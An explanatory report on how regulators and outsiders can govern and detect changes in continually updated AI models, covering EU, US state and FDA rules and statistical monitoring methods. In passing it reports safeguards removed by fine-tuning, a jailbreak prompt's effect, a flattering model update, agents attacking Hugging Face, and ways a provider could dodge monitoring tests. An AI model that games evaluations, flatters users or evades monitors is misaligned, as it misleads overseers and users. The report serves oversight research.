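These duties do not apply yet. The EU's Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since July 2026, postponed them to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already cover, such as medical devices. Most systems already on sale when the duties begin will be subject to them only if their design changes significantly. A provider whose system changes slightly every day could argue that no single update was significant enough to bring it under the Act.

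### General-purpose models in the EU

The Act's separate rules for general-purpose AI models already apply to new models. In guidelines from July 2025, the European Commission explained how it decides whether a model is new. It counts a model's lifecycle from the large pretraining run that gives the model its general abilities. It treats anything the provider does to the model afterwards, before or after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle.

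Under this view, a year of reinforcement learning does not produce a new model, even if the company renames the model. The provider can't escape its duties by calling its next product an update, because those duties last for the whole lifecycle. But a rule that applied only to new models would never require another assessment of a model that keeps learning from the same pretraining run, so the EU needs some other trigger for reassessment.

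A different test applies when one company modifies another company's model. Under the Commission's guidelines, the modifier becomes the provider of a general-purpose model if the modification uses more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Its duties are then limited to the modification. The Commission calls the threshold indicative and, when it published the guidelines, expected few modifications to reach it.

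To see how high the threshold is, suppose a company trained a model with 100 billion weights using 3 × 10²⁵ operations. The modifier would have to use more than 10²⁵. By a common rule of thumb, training takes about six operations per weight for each token, so fine-tuning the model on a billion tokens takes

6 × 10¹¹ × 10⁹ / 10 = 6 × 10¹⁹ operations per 100 million tokens, or 6 × 10²⁰ for the full billion.

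A customer that did this every day would need about 46 years to reach the threshold, even if regulators added all the updates together. Yet ten examples removed most of GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards in the experiment by Qi, Zeng and colleagues. Because the one-third test identifies companies by their share of a model's training, it doesn't identify the changes that matter for safety.

### The Code of Practice

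The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, also from July 2025, comes closer to a re-evaluation rule. Companies sign it voluntarily to show that they comply with the Act. Its safety and security chapter covers models with systemic risk, which the Act presumes for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations.

A company that signs the Code has to send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model, explaining why its risks are acceptable and stating the foreseeable conditions under which that explanation would no longer hold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reproduces a related part of the Code, which requires companies to define measurable risk tiers in terms of capabilities and, if they choose, propensities. The tiers must include at least one that the model has not reached.

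The company has to update the report when it has reasonable grounds to believe that its explanation has been materially undermined. The Code gives several examples:

- One of the conditions named in the report has occurred.
- The model's capabilities, propensities or access to tools have changed materially, for instance through further training or more computing power while it answers.
- People are using the model in materially different ways.
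- A serious incident or near miss has involved this model or a similar one.
- New findings suggest that the earlier evaluations were wrong or out of date.

These triggers are broader than most of the companies' own. They cover propensities and can apply even when the weights have not changed. They also measure change against the explanation in the last report, which works like a reference model, so small changes can add up.

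If the company deliberately changes the model, it has to finish the new risk assessment and the updated report before it makes the changed version available. In other cases, it has a reasonable time to finish them after learning of the problem. It then has five business days to give the AI Office the updated report.

For its most capable models on the market, a company must also provide an updated report at least every six months. It can skip the update if the model's capabilities, propensities and access to tools have not changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model is at least as safe as another that it has already assessed in the required way. The first exception is of little use for a model that learns every day.

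The main weakness is that the Code doesn't define "materially" with a number. A company could decide, perhaps reasonably, that a 5-point rise on a hacking test is not material. The AI Office could more easily disagree if the company had stated a numerical condition in its original report.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, applies to developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. They must publish a transparency report before or when they release a new frontier model or a "substantially modified" version of an existing one. The report covers basic facts, such as the model's intended uses and restrictions. Developers with annual revenue above $500 million must also summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk.

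SB 53 does not define "substantially modified". Each large developer must publish a safety framework that explains how it decides when a modification is substantial enough to require a new report. Another part of the same provision, quoted by METR, requires the framework to describe the capability thresholds the developer uses to identify catastrophic risk. A developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation.

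This gives developers wide discretion. One developer could define a substantial modification as a 5-point rise on a capability index since its last transparency report, which would make the law work much like a step limit. Another could compare each version only with the one before it, and might never have to report on a model that improves a little every day. Smaller frontier developers must also report substantial modifications, but they don't have to publish a framework, so outsiders may not know what test they apply.

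The law does add up small changes when it counts computing power. All later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning by the developer counts toward the 10²⁶ operations, so a model that begins just below that threshold can become a frontier model through many updates, even if each uses very little computing power.

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois's SB 315 use terms that match California's. This makes compliance easier for companies that operate nationwide, but it also leaves all three states with the same uncertainty about gradual change. A company could use one definition of "substantially modified" in all three states, and a weak definition would then have the same effect in each.

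### A year of daily updates

Suppose a company releases a model on 1 January 2028 and updates it every night for a year. Its score on a hacking test rises by 12 points over the year, and its refusal rate for harmful requests falls by 12 points. Each update moves each measure by only about 0.03 points, but by the start of June both have moved by 5 points.

A medical device with a similar decline in sensitivity would have to stop updating at that time if its plan allowed sensitivity to fall no more than 5 points below the original. The maker could keep selling the last version that passed. FDA would not have to notice the decline or make a decision, because the maker would have agreed to the limit in advance.

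If the company sells the model as part of a hiring system in the EU, a nightly change requires a new assessment only if it goes beyond the limits the company set and documented at the initial assessment and affects compliance or the system's purpose. If the company set no limits, the Act is unclear about whether to judge each night's update or the total change. Judging the total seems the better reading, because the definition refers back to what the provider foresaw in the initial assessment. If each update were judged separately, the company might never have to repeat the assessment.

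Under the Code of Practice, the company would have to update its report by 1 July if the model was among its most capable, and again by the end of the year. The duty could arise a month earlier if the company had told the AI Office that its explanation depended on the hacking score staying within 5 points. It would then have to complete a new assessment before releasing the update that exceeded this limit.

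In California, the company might have to publish a new transparency report in June, or not at all, depending on its own definition. The matching terms in New York and Illinois allow the same two outcomes.

| Regime | Duty | When it arises |
|---|---|---|
| FDA, with a change control plan | Withhold the update | At the first update that fails the comparison with the original |
| EU AI Act, high-risk system | New conformity assessment | When the total change exceeds the planned limits and affects compliance or purpose |
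| EU, model modified by its own provider | None for a new model, because the lifecycle continues | Not applicable |
| EU, model modified by a customer | Duties of a provider, for the modification | After using a third of the original training compute |
| EU Code of Practice | Updated report | Before a material change goes on the market, and at least every six months for top models |
| California, New York and Illinois | New transparency report | When the developer considers the model substantially modified |

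The Code's six-month interval is the only rule for general-purpose models that sets a date that doesn't depend on how someone interprets a small change. None of the rules in the table limits how much more capable a general-purpose model may become. A company can release the stronger model if it writes a new report and concludes that the risks are acceptable.

### Liability for what users teach a model

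Deciding that a model has changed doesn't settle who is responsible for the change. *When AI Models Can Continually Learn* (Wilf-Townsend, 2025) gives the example of a developer that takes effective precautions against racial discrimination by its model. A software company then retrains the model for the insurance industry. An insurance agent uses the product over time and unintentionally causes it to discriminate illegally against clients.

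The agent's actions turned a lawful model into an unlawful one, but the agent did not intend this and probably lacked the skill to detect or prevent it. The developer understands such risks best, but may have had no control over the later training. The software company chose to adapt a general model to a field with known legal risks, and it may be the only one that could have tested the product for those risks.

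Wilf-Townsend argues that current rules work partly because the same companies have both the expertise and the control. If models learn from their users, much of the control passes to people who know far less about AI. He thinks this also weakens entity-based regulation, which sets rules for how a company behaves rather than for each model, because important changes would happen after the company had finished its work. This objection is strongest when users run their own copies, since a provider that hosts every copy can still restrict what the copies learn. Goemans and colleagues regard entity-based rules as one of several additions to model-level governance, along with rules for complete systems, agents and cloud providers.

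The EU AI Act covers part of this problem by making anyone who substantially modifies a high-risk system its provider, with the provider's duties. Systems that assess risks and set prices for life and health insurance are high-risk. If the software company planned for its product to learn from agents, and the change stayed within that plan, the change is not a substantial modification and the company remains the provider. If it had no such plan, it might argue that the agent's employer modified the system by using it. A court might well reject that argument because it would reward the company for failing to plan. The Act also requires providers of learning systems to guard against feedback loops, in which a system's biased outputs become its later inputs.

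The EU's new Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, is clearer about manufacturers. It treats software as a product, and courts must consider a product's ability to keep learning after release when they decide whether it is defective. According to the directive's introductory text, a manufacturer should remain liable if it designs a product that can develop unexpected behaviour. However, the directive covers only death, injury, and damage to property or data, so the insurance clients in Wilf-Townsend's example would mostly have to rely on discrimination law.

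Wilf-Townsend sees a strong argument for holding users responsible when they deliberately train a model to break the law. Holding users responsible may not deter enough people, since some will avoid detection and others will have no money to pay damages. It also leaves open how much responsibility a developer should bear for building a tool that users could modify so easily.

All of these approaches require evidence of when the model changed. If the software company kept its old checkpoints, an expert can run the same insurance applications through each one to find out when the discrimination began. If the company also kept its training records, the expert can look for the interactions that caused it. Without such records, the three parties could blame one another indefinitely. A legal duty to keep checkpoints would therefore help even if lawmakers couldn't agree on who should pay.

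Wilf-Townsend expects regulators to face pressure to monitor models continuously or examine individual copies, and warns that this could threaten users' privacy. Regulators might instead set rules for how developers allow their models to change, as the FDA does with its plans.

### Whether device rules suit general-purpose models

Several parts of FDA's approach would work for a language model with few changes. A developer could list the kinds of training it intends to use, set limits in advance, compare every version with the original and the previous one, and withhold any update that fails. One plan can cover thousands of updates, so a regulator wouldn't have to approve each one. A rule like the one on predicate devices would stop a developer from switching to a new reference model without a full evaluation.

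The intended use is the hardest part to transfer to a general-purpose assistant. Fibresolve has one task, and the researchers could check its answers against diagnoses that specialists had made, usually with the help of tissue samples. A general-purpose assistant has no fixed list of tasks, and nobody has established the correct answer to most of the questions it gets. FDA also wants a plan to contain only a few specific changes that the maker can test, so a plan to train on whatever users ask would be very unlikely to qualify.

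FDA's comparisons are meant to stop a device from getting worse, and Fibresolve's plan would have allowed it to become far more accurate. A step limit instead restricts improvement, so a plan for a language model would need upper limits on dangerous capabilities as well as lower limits on safe behaviour. The closest parallel is FDA's scenario of the monitor that learned to predict emergencies, in which an unplanned ability leads to a new review. But the maker applies again only because it wants to advertise the ability, whereas a language model's users can find and use a new skill whether or not its developer mentions it.

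A narrower version might work. For example, a plan could allow a programming assistant to be trained nightly on users' corrections, but given no new tools, until it used up its drift budget for hacking and other dangerous skills.

Someone would also need to approve the plan. FDA can refuse to let a device onto the market. SB 53 requires developers to publish reports but doesn't require a regulator's approval before release. A developer could write and follow a change control plan voluntarily, or a state could accept one as the developer's definition of a substantial modification, but in either case the developer would set its own limits.

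FDA is unsure how its rules should apply to generative AI. In August 2026 it published *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*, which *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) describes as a request for feedback with 26 questions, not as guidance. *FDA Seeks Input on the Future of GenAI-Enabled Medical Device Oversight* (Hall Render, 2026) lists some of the difficulties FDA identifies. These devices may accept open-ended inputs, perform many subtasks and give different answers to similar prompts. They can also change in more ways than earlier software. *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices* (Crowell & Moring) mentions changes to the underlying model, prompts, document retrieval, guardrails and user interface.

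According to *When evaluation becomes intervention in clinical AI* (2026), FDA suggests that makers could repeat benchmark tests on a modified device. The paper is about language models used as judges, which score other models' answers and so help determine which updates go ahead. FDA's guidance on change control plans sets no standard for validating these judges. If a judge gives confident answers higher scores, for example, training could make a medical assistant more confident without making it more accurate, and the same judge would approve the result. The paper proposes that makers document an independent clinical evaluation of any update that a judge selected. It acknowledges that the proposal's feasibility and benefits still need testing.

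Many of these devices will depend on a general-purpose model from another company. FDA's discussion paper includes the option of a master file, which would let the model's developer give FDA information that device makers could then rely on. Applied Clinical Trials (2026) reports that filing one would not authorise the model for any medical use, and that each device maker would still have to show that its own product is safe and effective. A maker that uses such a model through an online interface could break its own change control plan if the developer updates the model without telling the maker.

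## How outsiders can notice an unannounced change

Device makers that rent a language model, like most programmers, researchers and regulators, depend on the model's developer to tell them about updates. They reach the model through an API, an interface that lets a program send prompts and receive answers. They can't see the weights, the system prompt or the servers, but they can send the same prompts repeatedly and compare the answers. Such tests can now detect very small changes for a few dollars a year, but they seldom reveal what changed or whether it made the model more capable.

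### GPT-4 in March and June 2023

In the summer of 2023, many users believed that GPT-4 was getting worse. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the same tasks to the March and June versions of the model and found large differences:

| Task | March 2023 | June 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Tells prime numbers from composite ones | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Writes code that runs as delivered | 52% | 10% |
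| Writes code that runs once extra text is removed | 52% | 70% |
| Answers sensitive questions | 21% | 5% |
| Answers them when a "jailbreak" prompt asks it to ignore its rules | 78% | 31% |
| Gives an opinion in a survey | 97.6% | 22.1% |
| Answers medical licensing questions correctly | 86.6% | 82.4% |

The code results show how easily such figures mislead. The June version put formatting marks around its programs, which stopped them from running. Once the researchers removed the marks, more of its programs passed the tests than before. A customer whose software expected bare code would have seen a sudden failure from a model that had perhaps become a better programmer. (There were only 50 problems, so luck may explain part of the gain.)

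The first version of the study did not include this correction. *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, a response from the time, objected that a change in behaviour is not the same as a change in capability. It argued that a model gains its capabilities in pretraining and that fine-tuning mostly affects which of them it displays. It also pointed out that the study had tested only prime numbers. On 500 composite numbers, the March version of GPT-4 nearly always answered "prime" and the June version nearly always "composite". According to the response, neither version could tell whether a number was prime, and only their guesses had changed.

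Chen and colleagues then added 500 composite numbers of their own, and the March version still did much better. The choice of numbers probably explains part of this disagreement. The response used only numbers with no factor below 30, while Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, about 95% of which have a factor below 30. The March version could spot some of these easy cases, such as numbers ending in 0 or 5.

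Much of the drop also came from the June version not following an instruction to reason step by step. Its average answer was 4 characters long, down from 638 for the March version. Without that instruction, the March version scored only 59.6%.

James Zou, one of the researchers, told Scientific American that it was very difficult to say in general whether the models were getting better or worse (*Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time*). Applying a step limit requires judging this, at least for dangerous skills.

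The comparison was possible because OpenAI offered both versions as dated snapshots. After a silent update, outsiders don't have the old version to compare with, and they first have to find out whether anything has changed.

### Comparing samples of answers

Two different answers to the same prompt are weak evidence that a model has changed, because language models choose their words partly at random. In the opinion survey, 27% of GPT-3.5's answers changed between March and June, but each version also gave different answers to 3% to 7% of questions when the researchers ran it twice. Outsiders testing for a change have to show that the difference between versions exceeds this random variation.

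Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, proposed a test with four steps:

1. The auditor chooses about 25 prompts and collects an average of ten answers to each from the API. The auditor also collects a reference sample of the same size. For an open model, the reference can come from the published weights. For a closed one, it has to come from the API at an earlier date.
2. A program takes pairs of answers to the same prompt and counts the positions where both have the same token.
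3. It averages these counts within the reference sample (a), within the new sample (b) and between the two samples (c), and calculates a + b − 2c.
4. It shuffles all the answers into two random groups, recalculates the statistic and repeats this many times. If fewer than 5% of the shuffles give a result as large as the real one, the auditor concludes that the model has changed.

Suppose two old answers agree at 12 of 50 positions on average, as do two new answers, while an old answer and a new one agree at 9. The statistic is the sum of the two same-version averages minus twice the cross-version average, or 12 + 12 − 18 = 6. If the model had not changed, all three averages would be about equal and the statistic would be near zero. Unlike KL divergence, this statistic can be computed without access to the model's probabilities.

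With about 250 answers from each side, the test had a median power of 77.4% against watermarking and several kinds of quantization (storing weights with fewer bits). When the model had been given a small amount of fine-tuning on computer code, the test detected the change more than half the time, even though its prompts were passages from Wikipedia. It nearly always detected when a completely different model had replaced the original.

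Gao and colleagues then tested 31 endpoints, each being one model served by one provider. Nine companies ran the endpoints in the summer of 2024, and all 31 were supposed to serve Meta's open Llama models. Eleven endpoints gave answers that differed from those of the published weights, at a significance level of 1%. No audit with a single set of prompts cost more than $0.93. Liang co-founded one of the nine companies, Together AI, whose endpoints all passed. The researchers disclosed this and said no provider knew of the study before publication.

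Other tests compare features of the writing. In *You've Changed*, Dima, Foulds and colleagues (2025) had language models write thousands of fictional reviews, news stories and tweets, and scored each text for features such as length, emotional tone and variety of words. They compared the scores of old and new texts with a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, which finds the largest gap between two cumulative distributions. If 60% of the old texts have fewer than 200 words but only 45% of the new ones do, the gap at 200 words is 15 percentage points.

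This method distinguished all pairs of OpenAI models in the main comparison, but it needed 8,800 to 22,000 texts from each model. A business that already stores its model's answers could use those instead of paying for new ones. It would then have to make sure that its customers' questions had not changed, because different questions would also change the answers.

### The probabilities of one token

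Before writing each token, a model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities, usually the top 5 to 20. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) found in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that these numbers contain far more information than the text.

One test sends the letter "x" and asks for one token of output. The log probabilities returned fluctuate even when the model stays the same, because servers process requests in changing batches and on different machines. The auditor therefore repeats the request, averages each token's log probability, and uses the average absolute difference between the old and new values as the test statistic. If one token moves from −0.50 to −0.56 and another from −1.20 to −1.16, the statistic is (0.06 + 0.04)/2 = 0.05. The auditor then shuffles the old and new samples together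 and recalculates the statistic to check whether chance could explain the difference.

Chauvin and colleagues compared this test with two others on 290 slightly altered versions of five small open models. The score below is the probability that a test gives a higher value to a changed model than to an unchanged one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The costs are for hourly monitoring at OpenAI's prices for GPT-4.1.

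| Test | Score | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| Accuracy on 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Gao and colleagues' comparison of answers | 0.670 | $146 |

The difference between the first two scores is within the margin of error, but the difference in cost is very large. The probability test could detect a single step of ordinary fine-tuning. Every test had more difficulty detecting low-rank adaptation. In one small model, a single step of low-rank adaptation moved the weights about 1/3,000 as far as a step of ordinary fine-tuning did.

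The main limitation is that most APIs don't return probabilities. Only 23% of the working endpoints on OpenRouter, a service that gives access to models from many providers, returned them. A provider could also recognise the test prompt and answer it with the old model, or refuse such short requests. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 tokens of output from its GPT-4.1 models on OpenRouter, though not on its own API. The company may have had reasons unrelated to monitoring.

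### 189 endpoints over four months

The test is cheap enough that Chauvin and colleagues ran it every hour on 189 endpoints from 10 providers. They collected over 1.7 million responses during more than four months of 2025.

The researchers compared each window of 24 hourly samples with the window before it. To avoid many false alarms, they reported a change only if the difference was large and at least 12 standard deviations above the endpoint's recent average. They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints.

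| Provider | Endpoints | Combined years of tracking | Suspected changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chutes | 71 | 13.0 | 11 |
| Fireworks | 14 | 4.1 | 9 |
| Nebius | 36 | 8.2 | 7 |
| Lambda | 18 | 3.2 | 6 |
| Azure | 4 | 1.6 | 2 |
| Crusoe | 4 | 1.1 | 1 |
| xAI | 14 | 2.8 | 1 |
| OpenAI | 19 | 6.9 | 0 |
| Hyperbolic | 8 | 1.8 | 0 |
| DeepSeek | 1 | 0.1 | 0 |

Thirty-four of the changes affected open-weight models, whose users might expect stability because the weights are public. This is partly because most of the endpoints in the study probably served open models. If OpenAI, xAI and Azure served only closed models and the others only open ones, closed endpoints changed about 0.3 times a year and open ones about 1.1 times. Companies that host someone else's model have a reason to alter it, since compression makes it cheaper to run.

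The researchers asked some of the providers about changes they had detected by the summer of 2025. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, and Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. None of the four confirmed a specific change, so the number of false alarms is unknown.

The study may also have missed many changes. A model that changed slightly every five hours would differ from the previous day's version by about the same amount each day, and the rule would treat that amount as normal. The zero for OpenAI therefore means only that the researchers saw no sudden jumps on 19 endpoints. The result does not cover ChatGPT itself, which has its own system prompt and may run different versions.

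### Cheap tests without probabilities

A later test, described in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026), gets similar results from text alone. It uses "border inputs", which are prompts where the model's two most likely first tokens are almost exactly tied. The researchers set the temperature, which controls randomness, to zero, so the model should always pick the most likely token. On a border input, however, tiny fluctuations in the servers affect which token it picks, so the answer varies. Even a very small change to the weights can break the tie, and the model then picks the same token every time.

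The program finds border inputs by sending many short prompts three times each and keeping the prompts whose answers vary. It then samples each of these 50 times as a reference. Later it sends them again and compares the new answers with the reference.

The simplest rule reports a change if a token appears in one sample and never in the other. Suppose two tokens are equally likely and nothing has changed. The chance that n new answers all contain the same token, causing a false alarm, is

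2 × (1/2)ⁿ

which is 25% for three answers and 0.2% for ten. In practice, the researchers sent five prompts three times each and averaged the change in the tokens' frequencies. On an extended version of the earlier benchmark, the test scored 0.9 at a cost of $2.20 a year. The best earlier test that used only text scored 0.61 at that price.

The researchers found border inputs on 78% of 131 commercial endpoints. They could not test two endpoints because these hid the model's reasoning, including the first output token. In a separate trial, they monitored 53 endpoints for 23 days and detected lasting changes on eight. Together AI's public change log confirmed one of these changes. On 29 January 2026, the company had begun sending requests for one Mistral model to a newer model twice its size, so products built on the old model were now using a different one under the same name.

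Miao, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Is Your LLM Relay Serving What It Claims?*, address a related fraud, in which a reseller charges for an expensive model and secretly serves a cheaper one. They ask the model to choose at random from a short list, such as numbers or colours, because models differ in which options they pick most often. An audit takes 250 requests and costs between $0.003 and $0.048 for the four models they priced. Audits of those models were correct more than 99.5% of the time. False alarms have little effect on that average, because only one in 16 of the comparisons involved an unchanged model.

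The test needs a trustworthy source for the real model, normally the developer's own API. If the developer itself changes the model, the auditor can only compare the new answers with ones saved earlier. *AgentProv* (2026) uses similar statistics for models that work as agents, but compares how often they choose each available tool.

### From detecting a change to explaining it

All these tests detect whether something changed, but the same alarm could come from retraining, compression, a new system prompt or different computer chips. On one Chutes endpoint in the field study, the tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same, probably because of a superficial change in how the software converts tokens into text. Miao and colleagues acknowledge that their test can't distinguish a replaced model from other changes in the service.

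An auditor can sometimes identify a replacement model by comparing its answers with those of known models. Miao and colleagues do this by calculating which candidate best explains the answers they received. But the method requires samples from each candidate, and outsiders have none from a checkpoint the developer has just finished.

The size of a detected change is also a poor guide to how much a model's capability has changed. In Gao and colleagues' audit, the distance between two versions' answers explained only 39% of the variation in how much their programming accuracy differed. Two altered versions of the same Llama model gave very different answers, but nearly all the answers were wrong.

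To find out whether capability rose, outsiders need to run tests, such as ordinary ones in mathematics or programming, and someone has to pay for them. A project called DailyBench tested five models four times a day, but its creator stopped after 40 days because it cost $5 a day, a small sum for a regulator.

Dangerous skills are much harder to test from outside, because refusals distort the scores and outsiders normally can't obtain a version without safety training. An outsider could therefore discover that a model had changed and got better at ordinary programming without learning whether it had exceeded a limit on hacking skill.

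### Constant learning, personal copies and mixed traffic

Detecting that a model has changed is of little use when the model learns constantly. Cursor updates its model every five hours, or 1,750 times a year. A test that detects a single step of fine-tuning would correctly report a change after almost every update, but it would not show which updates deserved attention.

As in a provider's own tests, a fixed reference works better. An outsider could save a large sample of answers on the day a model passes its full evaluation and measure the distance from that sample every week. If that distance suddenly started growing faster, that would be a reason to ask questions. But the saved answers cover only the prompts someone thought of at the time. If researchers invent a better test for deception a year later, they can't run it on a model that the provider has withdrawn.

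Outside testing is less informative when each user's assistant learns separately. A researcher can query only the copies in their own accounts, and learning from test prompts may have changed those copies in ways that ordinary use would not. Volunteers could test their own copies and share the scores, but people whose assistants help them break the law are unlikely to volunteer.

A change is harder to notice when only some requests go to the new version. Companies often split requests between versions, for an A/B test or because their servers are busy. Suppose the old version produces each of two tokens half the time on a border input, and the new version always produces the first. If all requests go to the new version, about eight answers are enough to notice the change. If only 16% do, the first token's share rises from 50% to 58%, and by the formula used earlier for refusal rates, detection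 takes about 600 answers from before the change and 600 from after.

Dima and colleagues found a similar limit. Even with 22,000 texts in each sample, their test did not detect when 1% of the texts came from a different model. And if a company assigns whole accounts to one version or the other, a researcher with a single account could miss the new version entirely.

### Complaints from users

Users try a model on far more varied tasks than any researcher does, and they notice changes that nobody has written a test for. They recognised the flattery of OpenAI's April 2025 update within a weekend. But complaints are unreliable evidence that a model has changed. Willison (2023), a software developer, was sceptical of claims that GPT-4 had got worse and thought that people were seeing more of its flaws because the novelty had worn off. He thought the lack of release notes mattered more, since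 it left developers unable to build dependable software.

*Test Before You Deploy* (Chishti, Oyinloye and Li, 2026) summarises Anthropic's public postmortem on three infrastructure bugs that made Claude Sonnet 4's answers worse in 2025, although the API looked the same to customers. One bug sent requests to the wrong servers and, at its worst point, affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Another inserted stray foreign characters into the text. According to Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, the bugs went undetected for weeks.

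The proportions help explain why it takes a long time to settle such cases from user complaints. Even at the peak, about five in six requests went to the right servers, so a user who got a poor answer and tried again would often have got a good one, and could reasonably have blamed chance. A slight drop in quality is also harder to prove than a visible error such as stray characters.

Chishti and colleagues' own trial shows the same difficulty. A database function that Sonnet 4 wrote passed all their tests one day and failed one the next, which they took as a sign of an unannounced change. But they ran each prompt only three to five times, and identical prompts sometimes gave different results, so chance is an equally good explanation. They recommend that businesses write down what they need from a model, such as valid output in a given format, and test for it repeatedly before adopting an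 update. This protects a business's product only if the provider lets customers postpone updates.

User complaints are least likely to reveal the changes that matter most for a step limit. People complain when a model gets worse at their work, but few will report that it has become better at finding security flaws, and those who would exploit that improvement have good reason to keep quiet about it.

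### Pinned versions and change logs

Providers could make most of this detective work unnecessary. Many already offer pinned versions, which are supposed to stay the same under a dated name. Researchers can run new tests on a pinned version long after its release, as Chen and colleagues did with GPT-4. OpenAI kept its snapshots for only a few months at that time, according to *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*

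A provider whose model learns continually could pin its reference model and keep it available until the next full evaluation. Anyone could then compare the reference with the live model by giving both the same prompts. Running both costs money, and an old version may have faults that criminals could exploit, so the provider might let only approved researchers use the reference. Pinning also protects customers who can't tolerate sudden changes, such as the device maker.

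A change log can give outsiders details that an alarm can't. A useful entry would include the date, whether the company had changed the weights, system prompt, tools or servers, and the new scores relative to the reference model. Legal reporting duties cover only some of these changes.

Outside tests can then check whether the log is complete. If a test detects a change on a day with no entry, a regulator can ask the company about that specific change. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues suggest using their method similarly, as a cheap alarm that prompts closer investigation. Neither the log nor the alarm would prove that the reported scores are accurate.

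### Commitments to weights

A company can use a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from a file, to make its log difficult to falsify. Changing a single weight produces a different code, and nobody can feasibly construct another file with the same code. The company could publish the hash of its reference model on the day the evaluation ends, without revealing any weights. An inspector who later receives the file can recalculate the hash and confirm that it is the model the evaluators tested.

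For a model with frequent updates, each log entry could contain the hashes of the new checkpoint and the previous entry. If the company then altered or deleted an old entry, the hash stored in the next entry would no longer match. The company would still have to keep the checkpoints, because a hash can't be used to reconstruct a model or measure how much it changed.

The hash should cover more than weights. In 2025, users of xAI's chatbot Grok on the social network X encountered altered system prompts three times. Two of the changes were blamed on rogue employees and the third on a bad update. A hash of the weights would have stayed the same each time. For the same reason, the record should also include an assistant's stored memories, tools and standing instructions, though the provider would have to protect private information in them.

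A published hash also doesn't prove that the company's servers are running that model. In principle, a company could use zero-knowledge proofs to show that an answer came from the model whose hash it published, without revealing the weights. But these proofs are far too slow for a busy service. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues cite a system that needs several minutes to generate a proof for a model with 13 billion weights.

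An inspector with a copy of the weights can check for changes more efficiently. *DiFR* (2025) distinguishes tests that compare the overall distribution of answers from checks that reuse the same random seed, the number that determines the software's random choices. If the provider reveals the seed, the inspector can rerun a sample of real requests. If the model hasn't changed, the tokens should be nearly identical, with any mismatches due to small differences between machines. The provider has to cooperate and entrust its weights to the inspector, so this is more plausible for a government institute or an evaluator inside the company than for the public.

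### Evaluators inside the company

In September 2026, Amodei committed Anthropic to embedding outside evaluators, and Altman promised that OpenAI would match this. They could answer the questions that API tests leave open. With enough access, the evaluators could run the reference and current models side by side, test versions without safety training, and read the records of each update. They could also choose which checkpoints to examine, so that the company couldn't prepare one for inspection.

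How useful the pledges are depends on the access they give evaluators. An evaluator who sees only the versions that managers select, or who needs the company's permission to publish, adds little to the company's own report. Steps the companies have taken since September, such as Anthropic's 14-day wait and OpenAI's safety cases, govern how they develop their own models and don't by themselves let outsiders see successive checkpoints. Evaluators of a continually updated model would need more than a visit before each major release. They would need permanent access to the update log and the authority to start a full evaluation when the drift budget runs low.

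Embedded evaluators matter most for models that a company uses only internally, because outsiders can't send these models prompts, compare their answers or collect complaints about them. Outsiders may learn about such a model from a published risk report, an employee, or an accident such as the attack by OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face.

The gap between internal and public models can be large. Suppose a company's internal model learns continually and gains 15 points a year on a capability index. Every six months, the company releases a snapshot that is already three months old. On release day, the internal model is 3.75 points ahead of the public one, and just before the next release it is 11.25 points ahead. A 5-point step limit would have required at least two further full evaluations of the internal model by then. The public snapshot would stay the same between releases, so tests of the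 API would correctly show no change.

A company could also leave internal updates out of its log. Evaluators could look for missing entries by comparing the log with records of computing use, since a large training run occupies many chips for a long time. Small updates would be harder to find this way, and changes to an agent's stored instructions need almost no computing power. To detect either, evaluators would have to run repeated, unannounced tests on the system that employees actually use.
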